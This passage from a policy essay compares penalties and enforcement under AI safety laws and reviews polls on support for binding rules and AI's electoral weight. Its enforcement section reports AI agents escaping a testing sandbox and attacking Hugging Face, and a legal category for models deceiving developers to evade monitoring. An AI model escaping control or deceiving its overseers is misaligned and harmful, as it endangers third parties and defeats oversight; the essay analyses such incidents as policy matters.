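| RAISE Act and SB 315, later violation | $3 million | 0.0075% |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| White House accord | Nothing | 0% |

The RAISE Act's caps were ten times higher before its March 2026 amendment, so older descriptions of that law are also out of date. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the current figures. For SB 53, a second California Legislature analysis confirms the $1 million cap and adds that the amount depends on how severe the violation is. All the figures in the table are maximums, so a real fine might be much lower.

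A fixed cap on penalties is highest, relative to revenue, for the smallest firms it covers. At $500 million in revenue, where a company becomes a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, 80 times the share for the $40 billion firm. The EU caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so its fixed amount sets a minimum for the cap.

Suppose the $40 billion firm could save $20 million by skipping a safeguard. Under SB 53, it would gain financially unless a court found 20 violations and imposed the maximum fine for each. Under the EU rule, a 1-in-60 chance of the maximum fine would offset the saving. This comparison leaves out lawyers' fees, lost customers and executives' own wish to behave well, all of which may matter more than a $1 million fine.

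The maximum penalty under SB 53 depends on how a court counts violations. A developer that published no framework for a year could be fined up to $365 million if each day counted as a separate violation, but only up to $1 million if the whole year counted as one. New York's penalty for failing to file disclosures may be simpler. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) lists it as $1,000 a day. If this is correct, not filing for a year would cost a company $365,000.

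The size of a fine also has to be weighed against how easily a government can impose it. SB 53's fine is much smaller than SB 1047's percentage-based fines, but the state can impose it for a missing document alone, without showing the actual or imminent harm that SB 1047's fines required.

### Three hard cases

A transparency duty with a small fine, like the one in SB 53, passes the tests. The law requires identifiable companies to publish a document, anyone can check their websites for it, and the Attorney General can sue if it isn't there. The $1 million fine is probably too small to worry a very large company, but a published framework lets employees and journalists compare what the company does with what it said it would do, and gives a state's lawyers a written standard. One weakness is that the law exempts false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in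 the circumstances.

A strict duty is harder to classify when no regulator can check compliance. From August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models had to comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2026. Companies still had good reasons to comply, since the date was public and the fines were large. They would have had much less reason if the Commission's powers had no starting date. This kind of duty is best described as binding but not yet enforceable.

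Most of these laws rely on companies to report their own incidents, so even a law with an agency to enforce it may lack an inspector in practice. In July 2026, experimental AI agents at OpenAI got out of an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. Illinois's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report. This tends to discourage the monitoring that a reporting law should encourage.

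Voluntary pledges are the third case. The accord contains no penalty, but it includes the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this". American consumer law forbids companies to deceive people about what they sell, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce that law without any AI statute. If a signatory told the public that an outside auditor examined its controls and no auditor had, a regulator could treat the pledge as a false statement. The argument would be stronger for the promises of an auditor and a board committee than for the promise of "robust" controls, because a judge can tell whether an auditor or a committee exists. A company could object that the accord expressed an intention, that no customer relied on it, or that the company had changed its mind and said so.

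A pledge can also acquire legal force through a contract. When OpenAI restructured itself in 2025, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with the company that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. The trade newsletter Shopifreaks describes the agreement in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report. Many AI companies have a safety committee, but OpenAI may have to answer to California if it dissolves its own.

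### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only two of the six texts could have led to a fine by the end of 2026. SB 53 was in its first year, and the Commission had been able to impose fines under the EU AI Act for about four months. Of the other four, SB 1047 never became law, the accord has no penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027.

The governments that acted against AI developers mostly used older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims, four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and the rest for negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT.

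California's case is closer to the subject of frontier safety laws, because it concerns how OpenAI tests its most capable models. Attorney General Bonta's office was investigating the Hugging Face attack by early September 2026, and at the end of that month it subpoenaed OpenAI for information (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Duball points out in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that such investigations were intensifying just as companies began adopting the White House accord. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry as a whole.

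Bonta sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, that it broke its own internal policies, and that it carried on despite signs that agents had already escaped. He also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

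These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes some of them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it briefed his office several times.

The cover of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law also forbids unlawful business practices, so the case could still include a breach of SB 53. The cover may omit SB 53 because that law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into computers. SB 53 also has a category for models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. That might fit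 the facts better, but the state would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. So the incident rules in SB 53, the only state law on frontier models in force at the time, may largely not cover the best-known AI safety failure of 2026.

Older laws also have limits. Under the unfair competition law, the maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, one four-hundredth of the cap in SB 53. But if a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum total would be $250 million. Public nuisance law lets a judge order a company to stop endangering people, but it doesn't define safe testing. A court would have to work out a definition from expert testimony, whereas a legislature or an agency could have written one in advance.

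In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho sees two possible benefits from the suit. A judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, or the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the second benefit may disappear if the parties settle first. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, which takes the states little effort and keeps their own cases possible.

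A lawsuit can also be a way to take a public position. Bonta's office announced its suit against OpenAI under the title *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which seems meant more for voters than for a judge. But if he wins, OpenAI will have to obey the court's order, whatever his motives were.

### Why "symbolic" does not mean "weak"

The six tests can show that a rule is weak, meaning that it requires little or carries light penalties. Whether the rule is symbolic depends on whether people value it for what it expresses or for what it makes companies do, which the tests do not measure.

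A rule can be modest and still be enforceable. SB 53 only requires large developers to publish a framework, but one that published nothing would be in breach, and anyone could check online. Broad laws can also go unused, as much of antitrust law did while Theodore Roosevelt had his reputation as a trust-buster. Public nuisance law covers almost any danger to the public, but it put no visible pressure on OpenAI's testing until Bonta used it. Lawmakers who want to look tough can therefore write a severe law without providing the staff to enforce it. Such a law would do well on the penalty test but badly on the question of who checks compliance.

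The accord is weak by nearly every test, and it is partly meant to reassure people. Its text refers to building "trust with customers and the public", and Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed it, wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology. It may still change conduct, because a company that had no board committee on AI safety before September 2026 and has one now could act differently, even though no law required the committee.

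Binding laws can also be symbolic to the public. Suppose New York's Attorney General collects $3 million from a developer for a second violation of the RAISE Act. If a New Yorker never hears of the fine but likes the law because the state stood up to AI companies, the law's value to them is symbolic.

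## What people support, and whether binding force matters to them

Pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047 at least three times between July and September 2024, and support ranged from 28% to 62%. The bill combined safety duties with audits, fines and lawsuits, and each question mentioned a different mix of these. The polls were therefore an early, unplanned test of whether hearing how the state would enforce a safety rule changes people's support for it.

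### Three polls on SB 1047

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran the first poll on 9 July. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reports that 59% of the 1,000 Californians polled supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Respondents read that the bill would require companies to run safety tests on advanced AI, and would make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if the developers had not taken appropriate precautions. They also read a case for the bill, about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a case against it, about red tape and companies leaving California.

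A month later the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, a memo that doesn't name the client, Rosenblatt (2024) reported that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Respondents read that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI models, that small startups that ignored orders from "state bureaucrats" could face fines in the tens of millions of dollars, and that companies might leave and take jobs with them. They read no argument for the bill and nothing about the dangers it was supposed to prevent. Just before this, they had read in another question that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

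Because people had criticized the wording of earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute wrote the third poll's questions with Dean Ball of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who was skeptical of regulating AI. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters in mid-September, after the legislature had passed the bill and before Governor Newsom vetoed it. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Of the three polls' questions, this one explained the most about how the bill would work.

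| Poll | Enforcement in the question | Case for the bill | Case against the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Liability for catastrophic harm | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Red tape, less innovation, companies leaving | 59% | 20% |
| August 2024 | New agency; fines of tens of millions on small startups | None | Companies leaving with jobs and investment | 28% | 46% |
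| September 2024 | Audits, new state board, civil actions by the Attorney General | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Power concentrated in a few firms, harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

Respondents to the September poll read that the Attorney General could take developers to court, and support was slightly higher than in July. This counts against the conclusion, which the first two rows alone might suggest, that hearing about fines turned Californians against AI safety. But a "civil action" is less vivid than a fine of tens of millions of dollars, so the September poll doesn't show that a bill can include large fines without losing support.

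The August question can't show the reverse either, because it differed from the others in too many ways. Besides adding the fines, it applied them to small startups, put "bureaucrats" in charge and left out the reason for the bill. The amount was about right, since the maximum fines for a model at the bill's $100 million threshold would have been $10 million and $30 million. But the mention of small startups was misleading, because that threshold would mostly have spared them. People may well have objected to ruining small companies rather than to fining large ones.

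Some experimental evidence also suggests that mentioning economic costs can lower support, even without any mention of fines. Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, surveyed people in six countries between April and August 2024 and tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and the alternatives to government regulation. All three kinds of argument could change support, but in most policy areas arguments about the costs of regulation reduced it the most. The study covered areas like data privacy and discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Still, a question that includes a warning about lost jobs should get less support for almost any AI rule, with or without a penalty. The objection in the September question, that the bill might concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source models (which anyone can download and modify), is harder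 to picture than losing a job.

Californians' views on who should regulate AI depended just as much on how the question was asked. In July, 57% said California should lead on regulating AI, when the alternative was to avoid harsh rules. In August, 51% wanted the federal government to handle it and 25% the state. In September, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive. Support for state action ranged from 25% to 57% within about two months, too short a time for many people to have changed their minds.

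The July poll is better evidence about enforcement than the comparison between polls, because the same people rated different parts of the bill. Safety measures against hazardous capabilities got 74% support, and holding developers liable for catastrophic harm got 70%. The margin of error was about 5 points, so the legal consequence lowered support little or not at all. A new Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance got only 53%. Most of the difference was uncertainty, with 34% unsure about the new office against 20% for the safety measures, but opposition was also higher, at 13% against 5%. Among Republicans, 36% supported the office and 41% were unsure.

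These opinions were not very firm. While 59% supported the bill, only 47% thought their state representatives should vote for it. When the pollsters asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive, not aggressive enough or just right, apparently without offering "not sure", 60% chose "just right". Most of them probably didn't know how strict the bill was, because no question in the poll had mentioned the size of the fines.

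### Required or voluntary

A direct way to test whether people care about binding force is to make them choose between a compulsory safeguard and a voluntary one. The AI Policy Institute did this in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute has an interest in the answer, since it tells politicians on its website that they "must act aggressively to regulate AI's next phases of development". It also chose the wording, this time without a critic as co-author, though it paired the case for regulation with a counterargument in the main questions.

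| More popular option | Share | Less popular option | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | 66% | Ban on more powerful systems | 21% |
| Required review | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% |
| Government-led standards | 62% | Company-led standards | 24% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | 63% | No regulation | 17% |

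The 78% to 8% result is the most striking, but it is weak evidence of whether binding force matters to people, because the losing option had no safeguards. The choice was between mandatory standards, meant to stop AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control, and no regulation, which left all responsibility with users. People who would have been just as happy with a sincere promise from the companies were not offered that option.

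The choice between required and voluntary review tests much more directly whether binding force matters, since voters get a review either way. They preferred required review by almost three to one, 65% to 22%. When the alternative offered no safeguard, the compulsory option led by 78% to 8%. The questions differed in other ways, but perhaps one voter in seven wanted a safeguard and didn't much mind whether it was compulsory.

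How popular a policy looks depends heavily on the alternative. In one survey, a ban on more powerful systems got 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards and 63% when it was no regulation, so campaigners on either side could quote an accurate figure. A ban on local data centers also lost support once the alternative included safeguards. Many voters seem to want a policy that addresses the danger seriously without going too far.

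"Required" can also describe very different laws. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both require things of developers, but for a firm with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine for a single violation under the EU Act is 1,200 times that under SB 53. A voter who prefers required review to voluntary review has expressed no opinion on that difference. The result is more informative about the White House accord of September 2026. It suggests that most voters would prefer a law to the accord if they were shown both and told that the accord was voluntary.

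The same voters also opposed removing state rules. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them act until Congress passes federal rules and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. These answers are mostly about which government should act, but they also suggest that few voters wanted to give up existing state laws without federal rules to replace them.

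### After hearing the case against

People who answer a poll in a few seconds may not have thought of the objections to a binding rule. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to address this by giving respondents a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side before asking what they think. Experts from both sides review these materials. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025. In it, 79% wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a government test before use, and 78% wanted the government to be able to audit such programs already in use. These programs are not the frontier models that SB 53 covers.

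Both proposals included a consequence for failure. In the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a program that failed the tests "would not be approved for general use", which is in effect a licensing rule. A company whose program failed an audit would have to fix it and distribute the corrected version. The questionnaire also specified that the government, or a third party it had verified, would do the checking. Few poll questions about AI describe so much of what a rule would enforce.

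Respondents also read arguments for leaving the matter to companies. One, which 64% found convincing, was that the industry had already voluntarily committed to testing its products and could move faster than the government. Another, which 62% found convincing, was that existing law already makes companies liable when their programs cause harm. After reading these arguments, 79% supported the compulsory tests, so it is unlikely that people choose mandatory rules only because they haven't heard of voluntary ones.

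The survey can't show how much the consequence mattered, because no group of respondents rated the same tests without it. The briefing also compared AI testing to the testing of new drugs, a system Americans know and many trust, which may have raised support. Respondents came from opt-in online panels, with a response rate of 7.9%. Bias in who answered could have raised the figure, but only a very large bias could hide a majority against the tests.

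The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents an earlier survey on the same ideas, from March 2024, in which 81% supported the tests and 77% supported the audits. That survey covered registered voters and the later one covered all adults, so changes of 1 or 2 points between them mean nothing. Between the two surveys, the White House published a plan that opposed regulating AI. The survey questions wouldn't have detected the rise in demand for regulation that Wlezien's thermostat model might predict in response. Respondents said whether a particular rule was a good idea, and someone who thinks it is can give the same answer whether the government is moving towards the rule or away from it.

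### Safety counts for more than who writes the rule

A conjoint experiment can show how much each feature of a policy affects people's choices better than a poll can, because people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or promote AI innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

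A proposal's purpose had by far the largest effect. Proposals for safety won about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%. This gap of 12 percentage points is about four times the gap between government and company authorship. It somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs. When the purposes differed, people chose safety roughly 60% of the time. By the same calculation, they chose the government's proposal over the companies' only about 53% of the time.

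That is far from the American poll of June 2026, where government-led standards beat company-led ones by 62% to 24%, or 72% of those who picked a side. Part of the gap comes from the choice of countries. In the experiment, Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred rules written by governments, but Indians and South Africans had no clear preference and Brazilians leaned slightly towards rules written by companies. The gap probably also reflects that voters in the poll had to guess what the companies would aim for. If "company-led" sounds like "less safe", a question that mentions only who leads will partly measure how much people want safety. Lundgren and Tallberg stated the purpose separately, so their respondents had less need to infer it from who wrote the rules.

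The same could be true of penalties. Some people may like the word "mandatory" because they want companies to face consequences, and others because it suggests that somebody is taking the danger seriously. The second group would value a binding rule as a symbol, even though it is enforceable.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment tests enforcement only indirectly, because it varied who writes the rules but not penalties, inspectors or the right to sue. Who writes a rule is a poor guide to whether it is enforced, since governments can write voluntary guidelines and California's SB 53 makes companies' own safety frameworks binding. A respondent who read that "technology firms" would write the rules could have imagined either an unenforceable pledge or a law like SB 53.

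Highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation, and more about whether government was in charge. Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. If the differences by social position extend to penalties and audits, the people most interested in how a rule works may also be the least worried about the danger it addresses.

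### A German preference for softer rules

Not every survey finds that people want binding rules. König, Wurster and Siewert (2023), in *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences*, asked 1,025 people in Germany to rate six ways of regulating AI assistants, such as programs that carry out spoken commands. Three were soft (information, labels and positive incentives) and three were hard (negative incentives, legal standards and bans). Respondents rated each one twice, as a way to make the assistants more transparent and as a way to reduce their energy use.

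On a five-point scale, Germans in the survey gave soft measures an average of 3.9 for transparency and 3.8 for energy use, and hard measures 3.5 and 3.6. This preference for soft measures is small but clearly not due to chance. All four scores are above the midpoint of 3, so the average respondent approved of both approaches.

The ratings also show that people noticed the difference between soft and hard measures. König and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer in similar ways. The six measures fell into two groups that largely matched this difference. People who liked labels tended to like information campaigns too, but liking labels was a much weaker predictor of what they thought of bans. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people can tell binding rules from gentler ones when they see both.

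It's harder to say whether the Germans disagree with the Americans who chose required review. Respondents in Germany rated the measures separately, so they never had to choose between a label and a legal standard. The hard measures they rated included bans, which American voters also liked less than standards. The dangers were very different too, since the German survey covered risks such as a voice assistant using too much electricity, while the Americans were asked about biological weapons. The German survey also took place before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. König and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer hard rules in studies of climate policy and pollution, but soft ones in studies of renewable energy and nanotechnology in food. They suggest that AI seemed less of an immediate threat. If so, the Germans' preference for soft rules could have reversed as the threat became more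 obvious, though nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

They also found that respondents who trusted technology companies less were less willing to rely on soft rules, as one would expect, but no more supportive of hard ones. This fits poorly with the idea that distrust leads people to demand enforcement. Concern for future generations was a better predictor, and was associated with more support for both kinds of rules.

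### Agreeing with everything

Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which is called acquiescence or agreement bias. This could explain some of the very high approval of AI safety rules. In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute used both forced choices and statements that people could agree or disagree with. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems got 86% agreement, and the least popular of three such statements got 82%. No option in the forced choices got more than 78%. The questions covered different things, so this gap doesn't measure the bias, but the higher agreement figures deserve less weight.

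Other surveys suggest that people approve of nearly any safeguard. Short and Casper presented 18 proposals to 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York in March 2025, and majorities supported 17 of them. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about 48 AI systems. The Act bans some of these systems, puts strict requirements on others and leaves the rest largely alone. Respondents thought that all 48 posed moderate risks and that governments should regulate them all, but they mostly opposed bans. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may support a minimum standard for every AI system, and that they may also have trouble telling more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones.

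The studies that tried hardest to be balanced show similar signs. In the seven-country experiment, people rated proposals as well as choosing between them, and even the less popular kinds, including proposals to promote innovation and proposals that technology firms would write, averaged above the midpoint. In the Maryland survey, 84% found it convincing that companies cut corners on safety testing to get to market first, and 69% found it convincing that pre-testing would give federal bureaucrats excessive power, so at least 53% must have found both arguments convincing. This may be good judgment, since both arguments have some merit, but a poll that gave only one of them would have found a large majority for that side. Brookings, in an article on a database of about 1,800 survey questions about AI, also notes that many people hold mixed or even inconsistent views.

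People can also support oversight without a clear idea of who should do it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2025. On a scale with a maximum of 10, 78% gave at least a 6 for the importance of having a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, and 48% gave a 10. When the researchers asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems, the most common answer was "None of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as a lack of opinion, though it could also be a sign of distrust. The two results don't contradict each other, because the second question was about running AI rather than inspecting it. Respondents to the July 2024 poll on SB 1047 were similarly surer about safety than about the office that would supervise it.

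Agreement bias can't fully explain public support for AI rules, however. In August 2024, 46% of California's likely voters opposed SB 1047 when they read an unflattering description of it. People approve of the AI rules that sound like sensible protection, and how sensible a rule sounds depends a lot on who wrote the question.

Forced choices are also much less open to this bias, because a person who likes both options still has to pick one, so the 65% to 22% result for required review matters more than the larger numbers around it. That result comes from one poll by an interested sponsor, but the Maryland survey supports the same conclusion, even after giving people arguments against compulsory testing. Together they make it likely that most Americans prefer a compulsory safeguard to a voluntary one when they see the two compared. The evidence doesn't show whether people have preferences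 about the details of enforcement. A person may want AI companies to face a legal duty but have no view on whether the fine is $1 million or $1 billion, or on whether the inspector works for the state or for an auditing firm the company pays.

### The experiment that would settle it

An experiment could settle much of this by varying penalties and inspectors at random. Respondents would choose between pairs of AI safety laws with the same stated purpose. The maximum penalty might be nothing, $1 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the inspector might be the company itself, an auditor it hires or a government official. If binding force matters to people, they should choose laws with penalties and independent inspectors clearly more often. These details should hardly change their choices if they simply like safety measures.

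The proposals would have to mention the same economic costs or none at all, since Gallego and Kuo's results suggest that even a hint of lost jobs could outweigh the effect of a fine. Researchers would also need to find out what enforcement people already assume. Someone who hears "law" may imagine fines and inspectors, so describing them would not change their support, even if they care a great deal about enforcement. To test this, a separate group could read only the law's name and purpose, say what penalty they expect, and then learn the real one. If their support fell when they learned there was no penalty, that would show the penalty mattered to them.

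The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. About 2,000 respondents in each country were enough for Lundgren and Tallberg to detect the slight Brazilian preference for companies. But nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a national AI safety law.

The closest evidence on whether binding force matters to people concerns international agreements. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Respondents compared proposals for international AI governance that varied at random in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, which problem they dealt with and who enforced them. Enforcement could be global, multilateral, domestic or absent. In a conference presentation of the results, the researchers report strong support for "some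 enforcement mechanisms", though the strongest preference was for agreements that many countries join.

So enforcement seems to affect people's choices when a proposal spells it out. But the experiment varied who would enforce the rules, not what would happen to a company that broke them. Varying the enforcer also mixes people's views on enforcement with their views on sovereignty, as Gallego and colleagues recognized when they designed the experiment. A Japanese respondent might reject global enforcement because she doesn't want foreigners to police her country, but still want heavy fines at home. The most useful comparison for national laws is therefore between domestic enforcement and none, because neither gives power to another country.

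## How much AI weighs against other issues

Politicians can't tell from high approval of AI rules whether anyone would change their vote over them. A survey respondent can support AI testing, cheaper housing and lower taxes without ranking them or giving anything up. In an election she has one vote per race, and each candidate has positions on many issues.

Suppose a voter gives the cost of living a weight of 10 and AI rules a weight of 1. If candidate A is 2 points better on the cost of living and candidate B is 9 points better on AI, A wins her vote by 20 to 9. She would still tell a pollster that she strongly agrees with B about AI. Something like this happened with data centers in the 2026 midterms, when most Republicans opposed having a new one in their area but still voted mostly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News.

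### Rating, choosing and naming

Pollsters measure salience in three main ways, and AI looks far more important in the first than in the other two.

AI scores high on rating questions, which ask how important or urgent a single issue is. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, in which 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% said it was very urgent. But respondents can call every issue urgent, so a rating means little without ratings of other issues to compare it with.

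In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026), 49% of American adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. More were very concerned about the cost of health care (69%) and the price of food and consumer goods (66%), and fewer about people being unable to find jobs (44%) and the stock market (18%). AI ranked in the middle of these economic concerns, but the question didn't mention safety.

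The most useful rating for AI rules comes from an AP-NORC poll taken shortly before the midterms, which asked registered voters what the next Congress should treat as a high priority. About 4 in 10 said new laws regulating AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, compared with about 8 in 10 for the cost of living and about 7 in 10 for ending the war with Iran. Investigating the Trump administration rated about the same as AI laws, and ending military aid to Israel rated lower, at about 3 in 10. The question was about regulation rather than data centers, but "new laws" could mean rules on deepfakes or jobs as easily as rules on frontier models.

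Rating questions that mention a vote are weaker evidence than they sound. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favored stricter guardrails for AI. The respondents knew nothing else about this candidate. A real candidate also has a party and a record on prices, and many voters would decide based on those before considering AI.

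The second kind of question makes people choose one issue from a list. This measures priorities better, but the result depends on which issues are listed. In July 2026, Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026) asked which of 11 issues should be "the top priority for U.S. Congress". Inflation and the economy came first with 22%, and AI wasn't an option. Issues that many people care about can also score low on this kind of question. Abortion got 1.3%, but few politicians would conclude that they could safely ignore it.

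Some polls let respondents pick more than one important issue. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters for the biggest and then the second biggest issue facing the country, so that an issue could register even if almost nobody put it first. Climate Power (2026), an advocacy group, used a "maxdiff" experiment, in which people typically see small sets of issues and pick the most and least important in each. AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in February 2026. Someone who ranks AI that low has little reason to find out whether a legislature has cut the fine in an AI law.

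The third kind of question asks people to name an issue without giving them a list. Pew's July survey shows how much difference this makes. Pew asked both halves of its sample which one issue they would most like to hear the congressional candidates in their district talk about, but showed only one half a list.

| Issue | Named without a list | Chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% |
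| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not on the list |
| Don't know or no answer | 27% | 2% |

Healthcare's share was almost five times as high when people could choose it from a list, presumably because of the question format rather than a change in how much they cared about it. An unprompted question measures what comes to mind first, and over a quarter of people named nothing. AI's 2% is therefore a better result than it looks. It equals the figure for crime and public safety and is higher than those for education and the environment.

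AI might have got more than 2% if Pew had listed it, as healthcare did when it was listed. But listing also raises the other issues' shares, and polls that included AI suggest it would still have ranked near the bottom.

### How 56% and 1% can both be true

In the 2026 exit poll, as CNN reported it, 56% of voters called AI and data centers either crucial to their vote for Congress (23%) or a major factor in it (33%). About 90% said the same of government corruption, and 89% of the cost of living. A few days later, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, ranked AI much lower, calling it "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

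The two results are compatible because the exit poll let people give as many reasons as they liked. Out of every 100 voters, 56 said that AI and data centers were at least a major factor, and 90 said this of corruption, so at least 46 must have said it of both. At least 35 of the 56 must have said it of the cost of living as well as corruption. If a pollster allows these 56 people only one answer, most of them have to choose between AI and at least one other issue they also rated as major, and often two.

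The combined measure also understates the gap between AI and the leading issues, which was wider among voters who chose the strongest word, "crucial". According to *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026), more than half of voters called corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living. Less than half as many said so of AI and data centers. If the two polls are comparable, only about 1 in 23 of the voters who called AI crucial would have put it first.

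These results may not be quite comparable, because wording matters here too. Mills doesn't give the full text of Cygnal's question or the other answer options, and asking what drove people's vote differs from asking what Congress should do first, as Cygnal did in July. Buchanan also said that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. So respondents to the same poll wanted action on AI, but almost none voted because of it.

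A third poll supports Buchanan's general conclusion. Just before the election, NBC News found that 3% of voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. In *It Was a Data Center Election After All* (2026), Christian Britschgi of Reason, a libertarian magazine that likes data centers, argued that people were misreading this figure. He wrote that 3% was a lot for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024. He also argued that voters dislike data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity bills, so the much larger figure for the cost of living included some of the concern about data centers.

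The first point is fair, though it shows that AI is growing as an issue, not that it weighs heavily against others. The second is doubtful. In the August 2026 survey that Talking Points Memo published, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage when explaining their view of data centers, and only 10% singled out utility bills. If Britschgi is right, the data center vote was partly about electricity prices, which makes it a worse measure of opinion on AI.

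### What the exit poll item measured

The exit poll combined AI and data centers in a single item, which news organizations described differently. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, which relays CNN's final data, and CBS News both call it "AI data centers", a phrase that would probably have made a voter who heard it think of a building. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, give the same 23% and 33% as figures for "data centers" alone.

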